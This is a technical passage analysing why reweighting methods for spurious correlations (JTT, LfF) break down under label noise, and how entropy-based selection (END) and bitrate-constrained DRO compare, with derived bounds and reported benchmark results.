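With ten classes, the upper limit on λ is 81 at 10% noise and 36 at 20%, nine times the two-class limits. JTT used a λ of 6 on the sentence-pair task, which has three classes. That λ stays within the limit up to an error rate of 25% in the majority, compared with 14% for two classes.

In the minority, most wrong labels no longer escape. Only one of the C − 1 wrong classes agrees with the background. The others disagree with it and enter the error set, which becomes

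(1 − p) · e_maj + p(1 − e_min) + p · e_min · (C − 2)/(C − 1)

With ten classes, eight out of nine mislabelled minority examples get extra weight. This fits Ahn and Yun's histograms of the weights that LfF assigned, in which mislabelled majority examples, correctly labelled minority examples and mislabelled minority examples all overlapped. For the random supervisor, correctly labelled minority examples fall only slightly as a share of the error set, from 32% to 31%. But the extra wrong labels have the same weight λ as the right minority labels, so raising λ does not help the right label against them. The right label wins if its share is larger than that of any single wrong class, which holds when e_min is below (C − 1)/C. In that case, for any λ of 1 or more, it also beats the class that the background suggests.

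At λ = 1, the error rate in both groups must be below (C − 1)/C. *Adaptive Sample Selection for Robust Learning under Label Noise* (2021) gives the same bound for evenly spread errors. Below it, examples with a given label still belong to that class more often than to any other. With ten classes, this kind of training could in principle work with 89% of the labels wrong.

Most of this safety disappears if the errors go to one class. An annotator who confuses two species of goldfinch always gives the same wrong label, so the two-class upper limit applies however many classes there are. A supervisor that relies on the background gives minority examples the class that the background suggests. These errors stay out of the error set, and the two-class lower limit applies, so the right label again needs a λ above e_min / (1 − e_min).

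### Soft weights in Learning from Failure

LfF gives each example a weight W that changes as the debiased model learns, rather than using a fixed λ. The table shows W for four pictures with a forest background. The biased model gives "landbird" a probability of 0.95 for all four. Both models' probabilities are invented, and the weights are calculated from them with LfF's formula.

| Bird and weak label | Debiased model undecided (0.5 for each class) | Debiased model has learned the bird (0.9 for the true class) | Debiased model has learned the opposite of the background (0.9 for "waterbird") |
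|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird, "landbird" | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Landbird, "waterbird" | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Waterbird, "waterbird" | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Waterbird, "landbird" | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

While the debiased model gives the two classes about equal probability, LfF has the same problem as JTT. The mislabelled landbird and the real waterbird get the same weight, about 12 times that of a correctly labelled landbird, which is above the limit of 9 for 10% noise.

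If the debiased model still learns to recognise the birds, the weighting begins to limit the harm from wrong labels. Both models now assign a low probability to the wrong label on the landbird, so its weight drops to 0.57, less than twice that of a correctly labelled landbird. The real waterbird's weight rises to 0.97. A waterbird that the supervisor called "landbird" gets almost no weight, which is better than under JTT, where it keeps a weight of 1.

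If the debiased model learns the opposite of the background instead, the weights reinforce the mistake, and mislabelled landbirds have about 44 times the weight of correctly labelled ones. LfF can end up in either state, and small differences early in training could decide which. This may be why, in the tests by Oh and colleagues, LfF held up under noise on Waterbirds but collapsed on CelebA. If the biased model were more confident, giving correctly labelled landbirds a probability of 0.999 instead of 0.95, their weight would shrink further, and the ratio of mislabelled to correctly labelled weight would rise in every column.

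### Better identification models

Real identification models do not follow the background alone, so their error sets also contain majority pictures, unlike in the idealised task. Liu and colleagues found that only about 118 of the roughly 257 pictures in JTT's error set on Waterbirds came from the minority, even with every label right.

For random errors in a two-class task, the composition can be worked out without this assumption. Let m be the share of examples that the identification model gets wrong when judged by their true labels, for whatever reason. A flipped label removes such an example from the error set and puts in an example that the model got right. The error set then consists of

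right labels: m(1 − e)

wrong labels: (1 − m) · e

Wrong labels outnumber right ones in the error set whenever the labels' error rate e is greater than the model's error rate m. For JTT's model on Waterbirds, m was about 5.4%. If 10% of the labels were flipped at random and the model's predictions stayed the same, its error set would grow from 257 pictures to about 685, and 66% of those would have wrong labels. In the idealised task, the share is 68%.

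The formula also means that a better identification model produces an error set with a larger share of wrong labels. At 10% noise, wrong labels make up 68% of the error set if m is 5%, 81% if m is 2.5%, and all of it if m is 0. The share rises because a model that has learned some of the core feature finds fewer minority examples but still finds all the wrong labels it has not memorised. If every label were correct, the only effect would be that it found fewer minority examples.

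Oh and colleagues prove a result for this extreme. Their theorem concerns a linear model fitted to noisy labels, with n features that each carry some information about the true class. As n grows, the model becomes almost always right about the true label. Take the fraction θ of examples with the highest loss, when a share η of all labels is wrong. The share of wrong labels among them is at least

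min(1, η/θ) − K/√n

where K is a constant that does not depend on n. If 10% of the labels are wrong, nearly all of the worst-fitting 5% of examples have wrong labels, and so do at least half of the worst-fitting 20%, apart from the shrinking last term. The random supervisor's error set contains 14% of the data, for which the bound would be 71%. The idealised task gives 68% because the mislabelled minority examples escape. A model that knows only the background and one that knows the true class thus lead to almost equally contaminated sets, though only the first set contains any minority examples with right labels.

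For the same reason, training the identification model with a noise-resistant loss does not solve the problem. Such a model correctly predicts the true classes of mislabelled examples, so they count as errors and enter the error set. In the paper on label spreading, Stromberg and colleagues tried this with α-loss. The identification model still selected the true minority examples at every noise level, but it also selected more mislabelled majority examples as noise increased, as the formulas predict. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell to 46% at 20% noise.

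### Clustered errors and memorisation

The limits on λ assume that errors are random within each group. Suppose the supervisor mislabels 5% of the majority group, but all of these errors fall on one species that makes up a tenth of the group. The upper limit calculated from the group's average error rate is 19. But half of that species has wrong labels, so its limit is 1, and any upweighting makes the final model learn the wrong class for it. The other species have no wrong labels, so any λ would be safe for them. Worst-group accuracy might not reveal the problem, since the species is only a small part of its group. Because weak models' errors are systematic, a safe λ could be much lower than their average error rates suggest.

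The limits also assume that the final model cannot memorise individual labels. A large network trained for long enough can fit a sparrow's wrong label and the right labels of similar sparrows at the same time. Total weight then no longer determines its predictions for the training pictures, and its prediction for a new sparrow depends on how far each memorised label influences similar images. The limits should be a better guide when early stopping or a strong penalty on large parameters prevents memorisation, as with JTT's model on Waterbirds. If the identification model memorises labels, the error set loses both the wrongly labelled examples and the rare examples with right labels.

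### Wrong group records

Theory about noisy group records helps to separate the harm of choosing the wrong examples from the harm of training on wrong labels. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, study a learner whose class labels are all right but whose record of each example's background is sometimes wrong. The learner gives each group a weight in inverse proportion to its recorded size. If π is the true share of each of the two minority groups and r the chance that a record is wrong, a minority group's recorded share is

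(1 − r)π + r(1/2 − π)

If minority examples make up 5% of the training set in total, π is 2.5%. If 10% of the records are wrong, the recorded share is 7%, and only 32% of the examples recorded as minority belong to it. The random supervisor's error set has the same precision, because the arithmetic is the same.

The consequences are much milder. For a linear classifier with squared loss, unlimited data and groups of a regular shape, Stromberg and colleagues prove that worst-group accuracy declines smoothly as r grows, reaching the level of ordinary training at r = 1/2 and never falling below it. One reason is that the weights adjust automatically, unlike JTT's λ. In the example, wrong records make the minority look larger, so its weight relative to the majority drops from 19 to about 6.

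The other reason is that a landbird on land with a wrong group record still has the correct label, "landbird", so giving it extra weight teaches the model nothing false. This agrees with the swap test, where it hardly mattered which pictures were in JTT's error set as long as their labels were right. A weak supervisor can produce an error set with the same 32% precision, but the other 68% of the examples then have wrong labels, and with enough extra weight on them, the final model performs far worse than one trained ordinarily.

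## How badly do the methods fail in experiments with noisy labels?

Oh and colleagues ran the most direct experiment. They randomly flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in Waterbirds and CelebA, then trained a ResNet-50 with each method. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with the spread between runs after the ± sign.

| Dataset and method | Clean labels | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
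|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ordinary training | 68.7% ± 1 | 64.8% ± 3 | 64.9% ± 5 | 62.9% ± 6 |
| Waterbirds, LfF | 71.0% ± 3 | 71.0% ± 0 | 72.6% ± 3 | 66.0% ± 4 |
| Waterbirds, JTT | 84.6% ± 3 | 56.5% ± 8 | 6.0% ± 3 | 2.7% ± 1 |
| CelebA, ordinary training | 48.7% ± 3 | 47.7% ± 1 | 48.0% ± 2 | 48.5% ± 1 |
| CelebA, LfF | 78.8% ± 3 | 8.0% ± 6 | 2.7% ± 2 | 5.2% ± 6 |
| CelebA, JTT | 82.2% ± 2 | 74.8% ± 2 | 24.5% ± 36 | 15.1% ± 16 |

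Label noise had little effect on ordinary training's worst-group accuracy. At 30% noise, it was about 6 points lower on Waterbirds and unchanged on CelebA, although average accuracy fell by 8 and 9 points. On Waterbirds, JTT led ordinary training by 16 points with clean labels, but trailed it by 8 points at 10% noise and by 59 at 20%. On CelebA, JTT still led by 27 points at 10% noise, but trailed by 24 at 20%. The same wrong labels did little harm without upweighting, so JTT's collapse must come from the upweighting. Boosting, an older family of methods that also gives more weight to examples earlier models got wrong, is well known to be sensitive to label noise for the same reason.

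These figures are for JTT with settings that suit clean labels. Oh and colleagues list a single λ of 50 for both datasets and report no retuning for the noisy versions. For a two-class task with random errors, the upper limits on λ at the three noise levels are 9, 4 and 2.3, so 50 was too high at all of them. Oh and colleagues did choose the training epoch by worst-group accuracy on validation data, but on Waterbirds at 20% noise the model from that epoch still scored only 6.0%.

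LfF seems to withstand noise on Waterbirds, where it had little advantage to lose because it beat ordinary training by only 2 points with clean labels. That advantage may be small partly because of the setting q, which controls how much the biased model's training downweights examples whose labels the model gives low probability. Nam and colleagues had used 0.7, while Oh and colleagues used 0.001. At 0.001, an example whose label gets a probability of 0.05 keeps 99.7% of its ordinary influence, compared with 12% at 0.7, so the biased model trains almost exactly as it would with ordinary cross-entropy. On CelebA, LfF with the same q led ordinary training by 30 points with clean labels but fell to 8.0% at the first noise level.

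### Accuracy below chance

Average accuracy shows more clearly what went wrong. JTT's average on Waterbirds fell from 86.5% with clean labels to 67.0%, 13.5% and 10.7% as the noise increased. All three noisy results are below the 77% that always answering "landbird" would score.

The averages appear to weight each group by its share of the training set, as in earlier work. Equal weights would put ordinary training well below the 96.9% in the paper. With these weights, landbirds on land make up 73% of the average, so a final model that averages 13.5% classified at most 18% of them correctly, even if it got every other picture wrong. Ordinary training classifies about 99% of them correctly.

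This fits the inversion predicted when λ is above the upper limit, where the model answers the opposite of what the background suggests and scores about 5%. LfF did even worse on CelebA at 20% noise, averaging 8.9% accuracy. Since there are only two hair colours, reversing all its answers would have given 91% accuracy.

The large spread for JTT on CelebA at 20% noise also fits this explanation. Three runs, one at about 74% and two near zero, would give roughly the reported mean of 24.5% and spread of 36 points. The corresponding average accuracy, 35.7% with a spread of 29 points, would fit one run at 77% and two at 15%. If so, the same settings sometimes produced a useful model and sometimes an inverted one, depending on chance events in training, and the mean describes neither outcome.

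The result on the artificial dataset, where JTT lost accuracy on the majority group, is also consistent with the upper limit on λ. Oh and colleagues added the error set 30 times, but the limit was about 9. With two classes, giving 20% of the examples a random label makes only about 10% of the labels wrong, which sets the limit at about 9.

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) describes a different failure on artificial data. Each example has a core feature, a spurious feature and many noise features, which a model can use to recognise individual training examples. JTT again put most of its extra weight on mislabelled examples, but the final model memorised them. It also memorised the minority examples, which received little extra weight, and still relied partly on the spurious feature. A model that can memorise wrong labels may therefore lose the benefit of upweighting without learning the opposite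 of the right rule.

The same paper added random label noise to Waterbirds and CelebA. With clean labels, JTT's worst-group accuracy was 86.6% on Waterbirds and 81.3% on CelebA, about as good as that of the paper's own method, which gives extra weight only to sets of examples that a simple function can pick out. With noisy labels, JTT did much worse than that method on both datasets, though the paper plots these results without listing the values. The paper took JTT's settings from earlier work, so here too they were not adjusted for noise.

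### The misfit at 10% noise

At λ = 50, the count predicts inversion at every noise level that Oh and colleagues tested. At 20% and 30% noise, average accuracy is low enough to support this on Waterbirds and for at least some of the CelebA runs. The prediction fails at 10% noise, where JTT still had an average accuracy of 67.0% on Waterbirds and 81.0% on CelebA, which an inverted model could not reach.

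Part of the explanation may be that the idealised identification model never misclassifies a majority example with a right label. Real ones do, and these examples then enter the error set and help to outvote the wrong labels. Suppose the identification model gets a share v of a majority group wrong when judged by the true labels, and the supervisor's random errors do not change its predictions. In a two-class task, the right labels keep the larger total weight if

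v > [(1 + λ) · e_maj − 1] / (λ − 1)

With λ = 50, v has to exceed 8% at 10% noise, 19% at 20% noise and 29% at 30% noise. So a slightly inaccurate identification model could protect the final model at 10% noise but not at 20%.

The error sets that Liu and colleagues obtained with clean labels suggest that CelebA was safer than Waterbirds. The Waterbirds error set held about 5.4% of the training data, below the 8% needed. Blond men made up 9.4% of the CelebA error set, and the data include only 1,387 of them, so the set held at most about 14,800 portraits, or 9.1% of the total. This agrees with the better result for CelebA at 10% noise.

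The agreement is rough, though, because the calculation applies to each group separately. In Waterbirds, the identification model's mistakes fell mostly on waterbirds on water, and it misclassified only 0.1% of the landbirds on land. According to the formula, the final model should still have learned the wrong class for that large group, but it did not fully do so at 10% noise, so something else must have limited the damage. The identification model may have memorised some of the wrong labels, which would have kept them out of the error set. To protect landbirds on land at λ = 50, it would have had to memorise about 84% of the wrong labels in that group. The choice of epoch may also have helped by stopping the final model before it fitted the upweighted labels.

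### More classes and retuned weights

Ahn and Yun obtained milder results, including two in which JTT clearly beat ordinary training despite many wrong labels. They used four datasets:

- Coloured MNIST, the same kind of coloured digits as in the original LfF tests.
- Corrupted CIFAR-10, with small photographs of ten kinds of object. Each kind has its own typical distortion, such as snow or fog.
- BAR (Biased Action Recognition), with photographs of six actions in typical places. Most climbing pictures, for example, show rock walls, and a few show ice.
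- BFFHQ (Biased Flickr-Faces-HQ), with portraits to classify as male or female. Most of the women are young and most of the men are older.

They measured accuracy on test sets without the training set's bias and averaged it over three runs. Their noise sometimes replaces a true label with the same label, so the table gives the expected share of labels that are wrong, along with the upper limit on λ for random errors at that rate.

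| Dataset | Classes | Wrong labels | Upper limit on λ | Ordinary training | LfF | JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST, 1% minority | 10 | 9% | 91 | 39.2% | 29.9% | 63.2% |
| Coloured MNIST, 5% minority | 10 | 45% | 11 | 70.1% | 58.0% | 77.2% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% minority | 10 | 9% | 91 | 25.4% | 24.5% | 23.8% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 5% minority | 10 | 45% | 11 | 31.9% | 29.7% | 24.5% |
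| BAR | 6 | 8% | 55 | 54.4% | 53.6% | 55.7% |
| BFFHQ | 2 | 5% | 19 | 71.4% | 54.4% | 70.2% |

JTT's gain of 24 points in the first row is surprising because most of the labels in its error set were probably wrong. If the identification model had learned only the colours, about 91% of them would have been wrong. But the errors were spread over nine wrong digits, so the right label could outweigh each wrong one at any λ below 91. The final model can then learn about shape from the minority images with right labels, even though they are a small part of the error set. In the second row, about 94% of the error set would have had wrong labels under the same assumption, and JTT still gained 7 points.

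Ahn and Yun also retuned JTT for each dataset and noise level. They tried λ values of 1, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and every row of the table has at least one value above 1 that is within the limit. On BFFHQ, which has two classes, only 1 and 10 are within it. The smaller losses could therefore come from the number of classes, the retuning or both. When they instead ran JTT on Waterbirds with its official settings and changed only the labels, it became worse than ordinary training as the noise increased.

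Even after retuning, a method could still do worse than ordinary training. On corrupted CIFAR-10 with 45% wrong labels, JTT was 7 points behind, although λ = 1 would have made it the same as ordinary training. The validation data came from the training set and had the same wrong labels and typical distortions. A model's score on such data mostly reflects how well it recognises the distortion, so it is a poor guide to the best λ. On BAR and BFFHQ, the differences between JTT and ordinary training are within the spread of the runs.

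The corrupted CIFAR-10 results also show that JTT can fail for reasons the limits on λ don't cover. At 9% wrong labels, inversion was unlikely and none occurred, but JTT still did not help. With 1% minority examples, ordinary training reached only 25.4%, so the objects were evidently hard to learn from so few useful pictures, and upweighting those pictures adds no new ones. The results table has no clean-label results, so we can't tell how much of JTT's failure on this dataset came from the noise.

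### Learning from Failure at low noise levels

LfF scored below ordinary training in all six rows. On coloured MNIST with clean labels and 1% minority examples, Nam and colleagues found it almost 24 points better than ordinary training. With 9% of the labels wrong, Ahn and Yun found it 9 points worse. Their network was different, so the scores can't be compared across the two studies, but LfF still went from better than ordinary training to worse.

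LfF can fail when only 1% of the labels are random. In *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation*, Duboudin, Dellandréa and colleagues (2023) coloured every MNIST digit according to its class, so that there were no minority examples, and gave 1% of the images a random label. The test images had the same colours and the same noise. Ordinary training scored 99.2% and JTT 99.3%, but LfF scored only 63.9%. Its training collapsed after a few iterations and never recovered.

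A companion experiment in the same paper gave 1% of the images a random colour and kept all their labels right. The two training sets look alike to a model that sees only colour, since in both about 0.9% of the images have a label that does not match their colour. The test digits all had one neutral colour, so they could be identified only by shape. LfF scored 94.8% and JTT 94.1%, compared with 65.9% for ordinary training. Duboudin and colleagues used a smaller network here than in the noise test, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, upweighting the mismatched images helped a lot in this experiment, where they were rare but correctly labelled, even though LfF's version of it severely reduced accuracy in the noise test, where they were mislabelled.

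JTT's score of 99.3% in the noise test is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because the test images had the usual colours and a classifier that used only colour would also have scored about 99%. The result shows that JTT did not learn to reject the colours. It was very unlikely to do so, because with ten classes and 0.9% wrong labels the upper limit on λ is about 990, nearly ten times the largest λ in the JTT paper.

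LfF may have collapsed because it has no such fixed λ. Its weight for an easy example approaches zero as the biased model becomes more certain, so the ratio between the weights of hard and easy examples can grow without bound. Suppose the biased model gives the true class of every image a probability of 0.99999, the debiased model gives it 0.9, and both divide the rest evenly among the other classes. LfF then gives a mislabelled image a weight of 0.75 and a correctly labelled one a weight of about 0.0001, a ratio of nearly 8,000, which is well above 990. These probabilities are invented, but a biased model can easily become this confident when colour predicts almost every label. The unbounded ratio would also explain why having ten classes protected JTT on coloured MNIST but not LfF.

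### Natural label errors

The experiments so far used artificial noise, which affects every group alike, but real errors may affect some groups more than others. Oh and colleagues included one test with naturally occurring errors, in which a model predicts how strongly a drug molecule binds to a protein. The recorded values are noisy because measurements vary with laboratory conditions. The task also has a shortcut, because a model can often predict the value from the drug or the protein alone, without learning how the two interact. The groups in this test are the individual drugs and proteins.

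JTT and LfF are classification methods, but this task requires predicting a number. Oh and colleagues therefore built a stand-in that trains one model, selects the examples with the largest losses, and trains a second model on data with extra copies of those examples. On the Davis dataset, the stand-in raised the mean squared error in the worst group from 0.86 with ordinary training to 1.20, and the overall error from 0.27 to 0.30. It also brought no improvement on a second dataset, KIBA.

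Oh and colleagues blame the noisy measurements for this, which is plausible, but the test cannot confirm it because there is no clean version of the data to try the stand-in on. The examples with the largest losses could also have been poor choices for another reason, such as having values that are hard to predict even when measured accurately. The spread between runs on Davis was also large, at 0.14 for ordinary training and 0.24 for the stand-in, compared with a difference of 0.34 between the two methods' worst-group errors.

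Waterbirds contains some mislabelled pictures, as Jo and colleagues note, so JTT's published worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on that dataset was already achieved with some natural label noise. At λ = 100, wrong labels would outweigh right ones among the 3,498 landbirds on land if about 35 of them were mislabelled as waterbirds and all 35 entered the error set. JTT's error set contained only about 4 pictures with a land background and the label "landbird", but about 49 with a land background and the label "waterbird". Any landbirds on land mislabelled as waterbirds would be among those 49, though the good worst-group accuracy suggests that there were few of them.

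Other image collections may have more errors. Duboudin and colleagues cite an estimate that 3.3% of the labels in common vision datasets are wrong. If such errors fell evenly on both groups of a two-class task, the upper limit on λ would be about 29, below the values of 50 and 100 that JTT used on its two image datasets. Jo and colleagues' version of coloured MNIST has 25% wrong labels by construction, which would lower the limit to 3 in a two-class task.

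## Which other signals separate minority examples from mislabelled ones?

Mislabelled examples get into the error set because membership depends on the given label. Oh and colleagues' entropy-based debiasing (END) instead selects images a model is unsure about, without looking at their labels. Bitrate-constrained DRO (BR-DRO) still looks for badly fitted examples, but it upweights only sets of them that a simple rule can describe.

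### Predictive entropy

If a model gives "landbird" a probability of s, its predictive entropy for that picture is

H = −s log s − (1 − s) log(1 − s)

With natural logarithms, H is 0 when the model gives one class a probability of 1, and 0.69 when it gives each class a probability of 0.5. The formula does not include the given label, so the label can affect H only through the model's training.

Entropy can identify minority examples if the model has learned something about both the background and the bird. The two agree in a majority picture, so its prediction has low entropy, but they conflict in a minority picture, which raises the entropy. The table uses invented numbers, with the background moving the model's log-odds by 3 and the bird moving them by 2.

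| Picture and weak label | Probability of "landbird" | Loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land, "landbird" | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Landbird on land, "waterbird" | 0.99 | 5.01 | 0.04 |
| Waterbird on land, "waterbird" | 0.73 | 1.31 | 0.58 |
| Waterbird on land, "landbird" | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.58 |

The mislabelled landbird has the highest loss by far. The two waterbirds have the highest entropy, whatever their labels.

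A model that has learned only the background cannot make this distinction. Its log-odds are 3 for every picture on land, so its entropy is 0.19 for landbirds and waterbirds alike. A model that has learned too well cannot make it either. If 10% of the labels are flipped at random and the model gives every picture the correct probabilities, its more likely label has a probability of 90% in both groups. Entropy selection therefore needs a model that still uses both features and is uncertain when they conflict, whereas an error set can be built from a model that has learned only the background.

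### What the entropy theorem proves

Oh and colleagues support their method with a theorem about a simple two-class problem. Each input has many binary features that are independent given the true class. Each feature is more common in one class than in the other by at least a set margin. A share η of the labels, less than one half, is flipped at random, so the noise rate is the same in every group. The model is linear and minimises squared error on unlimited data.

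The theorem ranks the examples of each true class by a weighted count of the features that indicate that class. Examples with a low count are hard to classify from the usual cues. If there are enough features, nearly all the highest-entropy examples come from the bottom of this ranking. The ranking uses only the true labels, and the result holds for any η below one half.

Label noise does no harm because of its effect on the model's coefficients. Let feature i be present with probability aᵢ in one class and bᵢ in the other, and let vᵢ be its average variance within a class. The coefficient of feature i is then

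βᵢ = K (1 − 2η) (aᵢ − bᵢ) / vᵢ

where K is positive and does not depend on the noise. The model's constant term shrinks by the same factor, 1 − 2η. At 30% noise, every score is 0.4 times what it would have been with clean labels. The model is less confident about everything, but the order of the examples by entropy stays exactly the same. Since the noise is random, about a share η of the selected examples have wrong labels, as in the data as a whole.

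The theorem gives weaker support to the claim that entropy finds minority groups. Its count does not distinguish core features from spurious ones, so a low count means only that an example is unusual for its class. The independence assumption also fails in Waterbirds, where one background determines thousands of pixels. And the theorem describes high-entropy examples, so it does not guarantee that every minority example has high entropy.

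### The END algorithm

Neural networks cause two problems that the linear model does not have. They can memorise wrong labels, and Oh and colleagues note that a network's entropy on mislabelled examples rises while it is fitting them. They also tend to be overconfident, which would hide the minority examples. END deals with both when it trains its identification model:

1. Train the identification model with an absolute-error loss, 2(1 − s_y), where s_y is the probability that the model gives to the given label.
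2. Add a penalty on confident predictions, which is the negative of the entropy multiplied by a chosen strength.
3. Add random noise to each parameter update, save the parameters at regular intervals, and average the predictions of the saved versions. On Waterbirds, Oh and colleagues trained for 50 epochs and saved every five.
4. Compute the entropy of each training example's averaged prediction and fit a Gamma distribution, a skewed bell curve for positive numbers, to these values. Select the examples that lie beyond a chosen cut-off in its upper tail.
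5. Add extra copies of the selected examples to the training set, 100 on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA, and train the final model on it in the ordinary way.

The absolute-error loss is twice the generalized cross-entropy with q = 1, so badly fitted examples have even less influence than they do on LfF's biased model, which uses q = 0.7. END uses this loss to resist wrong labels, but the loss probably also makes the model confident in the background, as in LfF. The penalty in step 2 works against that confidence.

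### Results of END

The table gives worst-group accuracy from the experiments in which JTT collapsed. For comparison, it includes ordinary training with generalized cross-entropy and Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA). SSA learns to predict the spurious feature from a small set of examples whose groups are recorded, then minimises the loss of the predicted group with the highest loss.

| Dataset and method | Clean labels | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
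|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, END | 82.8% ± 1 | 84.2% ± 1 | 83.2% ± 1 | 81.8% ± 1 |
| Waterbirds, SSA | 88.7% ± 1 | 87.2% ± 1 | 80.3% ± 0 | 74.7% ± 2 |
| Waterbirds, GCE only | 67.4% ± 1 | 66.5% ± 3 | 65.1% ± 4 | 66.0% ± 7 |
| CelebA, END | 82.6% ± 2 | 79.7% ± 1 | 81.1% ± 2 | 77.8% ± 3 |
| CelebA, SSA | 89.9% ± 0 | 73.5% ± 1 | 67.4% ± 1 | 63.2% ± 2 |
| CelebA, GCE only | 50.2% ± 3 | 52.4% ± 1 | 52.2% ± 2 | 52.6% ± 4 |

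As label noise rose from zero to 30%, END's worst-group accuracy fell by 1 point on Waterbirds and about 5 on CelebA. Its average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 93.4% to 85.4%, so the noise there mostly affected examples outside the worst group. With clean labels, END's worst-group accuracy was 6 to 7 points below SSA's, and on Waterbirds it was still lower at 10% noise. A noise-resistant loss without any upweighting did little for the worst group.

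END's hundred extra copies did not invert the final model on Waterbirds, even though the upper limit on λ for an error set is only 2.3 at 30% noise. This is expected, because END ignores the given label when it selects examples, so its selection cannot change the ratio of right to wrong labels among similar pictures. If 70% of the labels on waterbirds in forests are right, 70% of the selected ones are right too, and the right labels outweigh the wrong ones at any λ.

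At 30% noise on Waterbirds, minority pictures made up at most 30% of the set END selected. In the idealised task, an error set at that noise level would be only about 11% minority examples, and the rest would all be mislabelled.

Oh and colleagues also removed parts of the identification model's training, again at 30% noise. Ordinary training is added to the table for comparison.

| Version | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
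|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full END | 85.4% | 81.8% | 89.2% | 77.8% |
| No confidence penalty | 88.8% | 57.0% | 90.1% | 75.7% |
| No absolute-error loss | 93.2% | 45.9% | 72.5% | 61.8% |
| Neither | 78.7% | 71.6% | 69.8% | 61.1% |
| Ordinary training | 89.3% | 62.9% | 85.8% | 48.5% |

They conclude that entropy itself contributes most, because every version beat JTT by at least 40 points. But JTT had collapsed, so beating it is weak evidence. On Waterbirds, the versions with only one of the two parts did worse than both ordinary training and the version with neither part. One version averaged 93.2% but scored 45.9% on its worst group, which is typical of a model that relies on the background, so it probably selected few minority pictures. The penalty also needed very different strengths on the two datasets, 0.3 on Waterbirds and 0.001 on CelebA. Entropy seems to be a good signal only when the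 identification model's confidence is tuned well.

In the drug-binding task, which has natural measurement errors, END selects examples by how much the saved versions of the model disagree. On the Davis dataset, its worst-group error was 0.79, compared with 0.86 for ordinary training and 1.20 for the stand-in that upweights large losses. END's gain over ordinary training is smaller than the spread between runs, but it avoided the increase in error caused by upweighting large losses.

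### Uncertainty as a sign of wrong labels

*Uncertainty Based Detection and Relabeling of Noisy Image Labels* (2019) uses uncertainty for the opposite purpose. It reports that predictive uncertainty, measured with several networks and random changes to them, is very effective at finding wrong labels. The two uses are compatible if the networks differ in how far they have memorised their labels, since entropy rises on mislabelled examples as a network starts to fit them. High entropy can therefore mean that a picture is rare or that similar pictures have conflicting labels. Oh and colleagues suggest separating these two sources of uncertainty in future work.

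Combining entropy with loss does not always help. *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification?* (2020) gives more weight to examples with low loss and high uncertainty, and zero weight to examples for which the model consistently predicts a different label from the one given. A correctly labelled waterbird in a forest would get zero weight if the model consistently called it a landbird because of the trees. Ahn and Yun instead combine entropy with a separate noise-removal step.

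### Simplicity

BR-DRO keeps the loss as its signal but restricts which examples can get extra weight together. The paper sets up training as a game between a learner h, which minimises a weighted loss, and an adversary, which chooses the weights w to make that loss as large as possible:

min over h, max over w in W(γ), of the average of w(x, y) · ℓ(h(x), y)

W(γ) contains only weightings that take little information to describe, and γ sets the limit. Without this restriction, the adversary can put weight on any hard examples, and the method becomes CVaR DRO. With a small γ, it can choose a set such as "pictures labelled 'waterbird' with a land background", but it cannot list individual pictures. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* argues that rare groups usually have a simple description of this kind, while randomly mislabelled examples have nothing in common.

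In practice, the adversary is a small model that takes the learner's internal features and the given label and returns a weight between 0 and 1. It maximises

average of w(x, y) · (ℓ − c) − β · complexity(w)

where c is a loss threshold, set so that about 5% of examples exceed it on Waterbirds and CelebA. One version of the adversary has a hidden layer and measures complexity by how much information about the picture passes through it. The other is linear and uses the sum of its squared parameters. The learner and the adversary take turns to update.

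With clean labels, the hidden-layer version scored 86.3% in the worst group on Waterbirds and 80.9% on CelebA, against 75.5% and 64.7% for CVaR DRO. The highest-weighted tenth of the training data contained a larger share of minority examples than with JTT, and weakening the penalty moved the results back towards those of CVaR DRO. With random label noise, BR-DRO did much better than both CVaR DRO and JTT on the two image datasets. On the noisy artificial data where JTT had failed, an adversary limited to a few features upweighted only the minority examples, and the learner relied on the core feature.

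The argument about random noise has a gap, though. The adversary's input includes the given label, so simplicity alone would not keep out all the wrong labels. The rule "labelled 'waterbird', on land" is just as simple when 10% of the Waterbirds labels are wrong at random, but seven out of eight of the pictures it covers are then mislabelled landbirds. The same pictures would be in the error set of a model that uses only the background.

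Part of the method's robustness on the image datasets may therefore come from another effect of the penalty, which is to limit how sharply the weights can differ. If the adversary can only vary them between 0.3 and 0.7, for example, the largest ratio between two weights is 2.3, well below the upper limit of 9 for 10% noise. This explanation is an inference from the count. Comparing the weights of mislabelled and correctly labelled pictures on noisy Waterbirds would test it.

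### Systematic errors and entropy

An error set includes majority examples with wrong labels and leaves out minority examples with wrong labels. Entropy selects minority examples and leaves out majority ones, whether their labels are right or wrong. The table compares the two methods for the three supervisors from the idealised task, assuming that entropy selects the whole minority and nothing else.

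| Supervisor | e_maj | e_min | Right labels, error set | Right labels, entropy set | Workable λ, error set | Workable λ, entropy set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errs at random | 0.10 | 0.10 | 32% | 90% | Up to 9 | Any |
| Leans on the background | 0.05 | 0.60 | 30% | 40% | 1.5 to 19 | None |
| Relies on the background entirely | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0% | 0% | None | None |

When the supervisor relies on the background, the entropy set has a larger share of right labels than the error set but leads to a worse result, because its wrong labels are on the same kind of picture as its right ones. Of 100 waterbirds on land, 60 are labelled "landbird". At λ = 50, these 60 wrong labels have a total weight of 3,000, while the 40 right labels have a total weight of 2,000. The wrong labels in the error set are on landbirds on land, where the many right labels outside the set counteract them.

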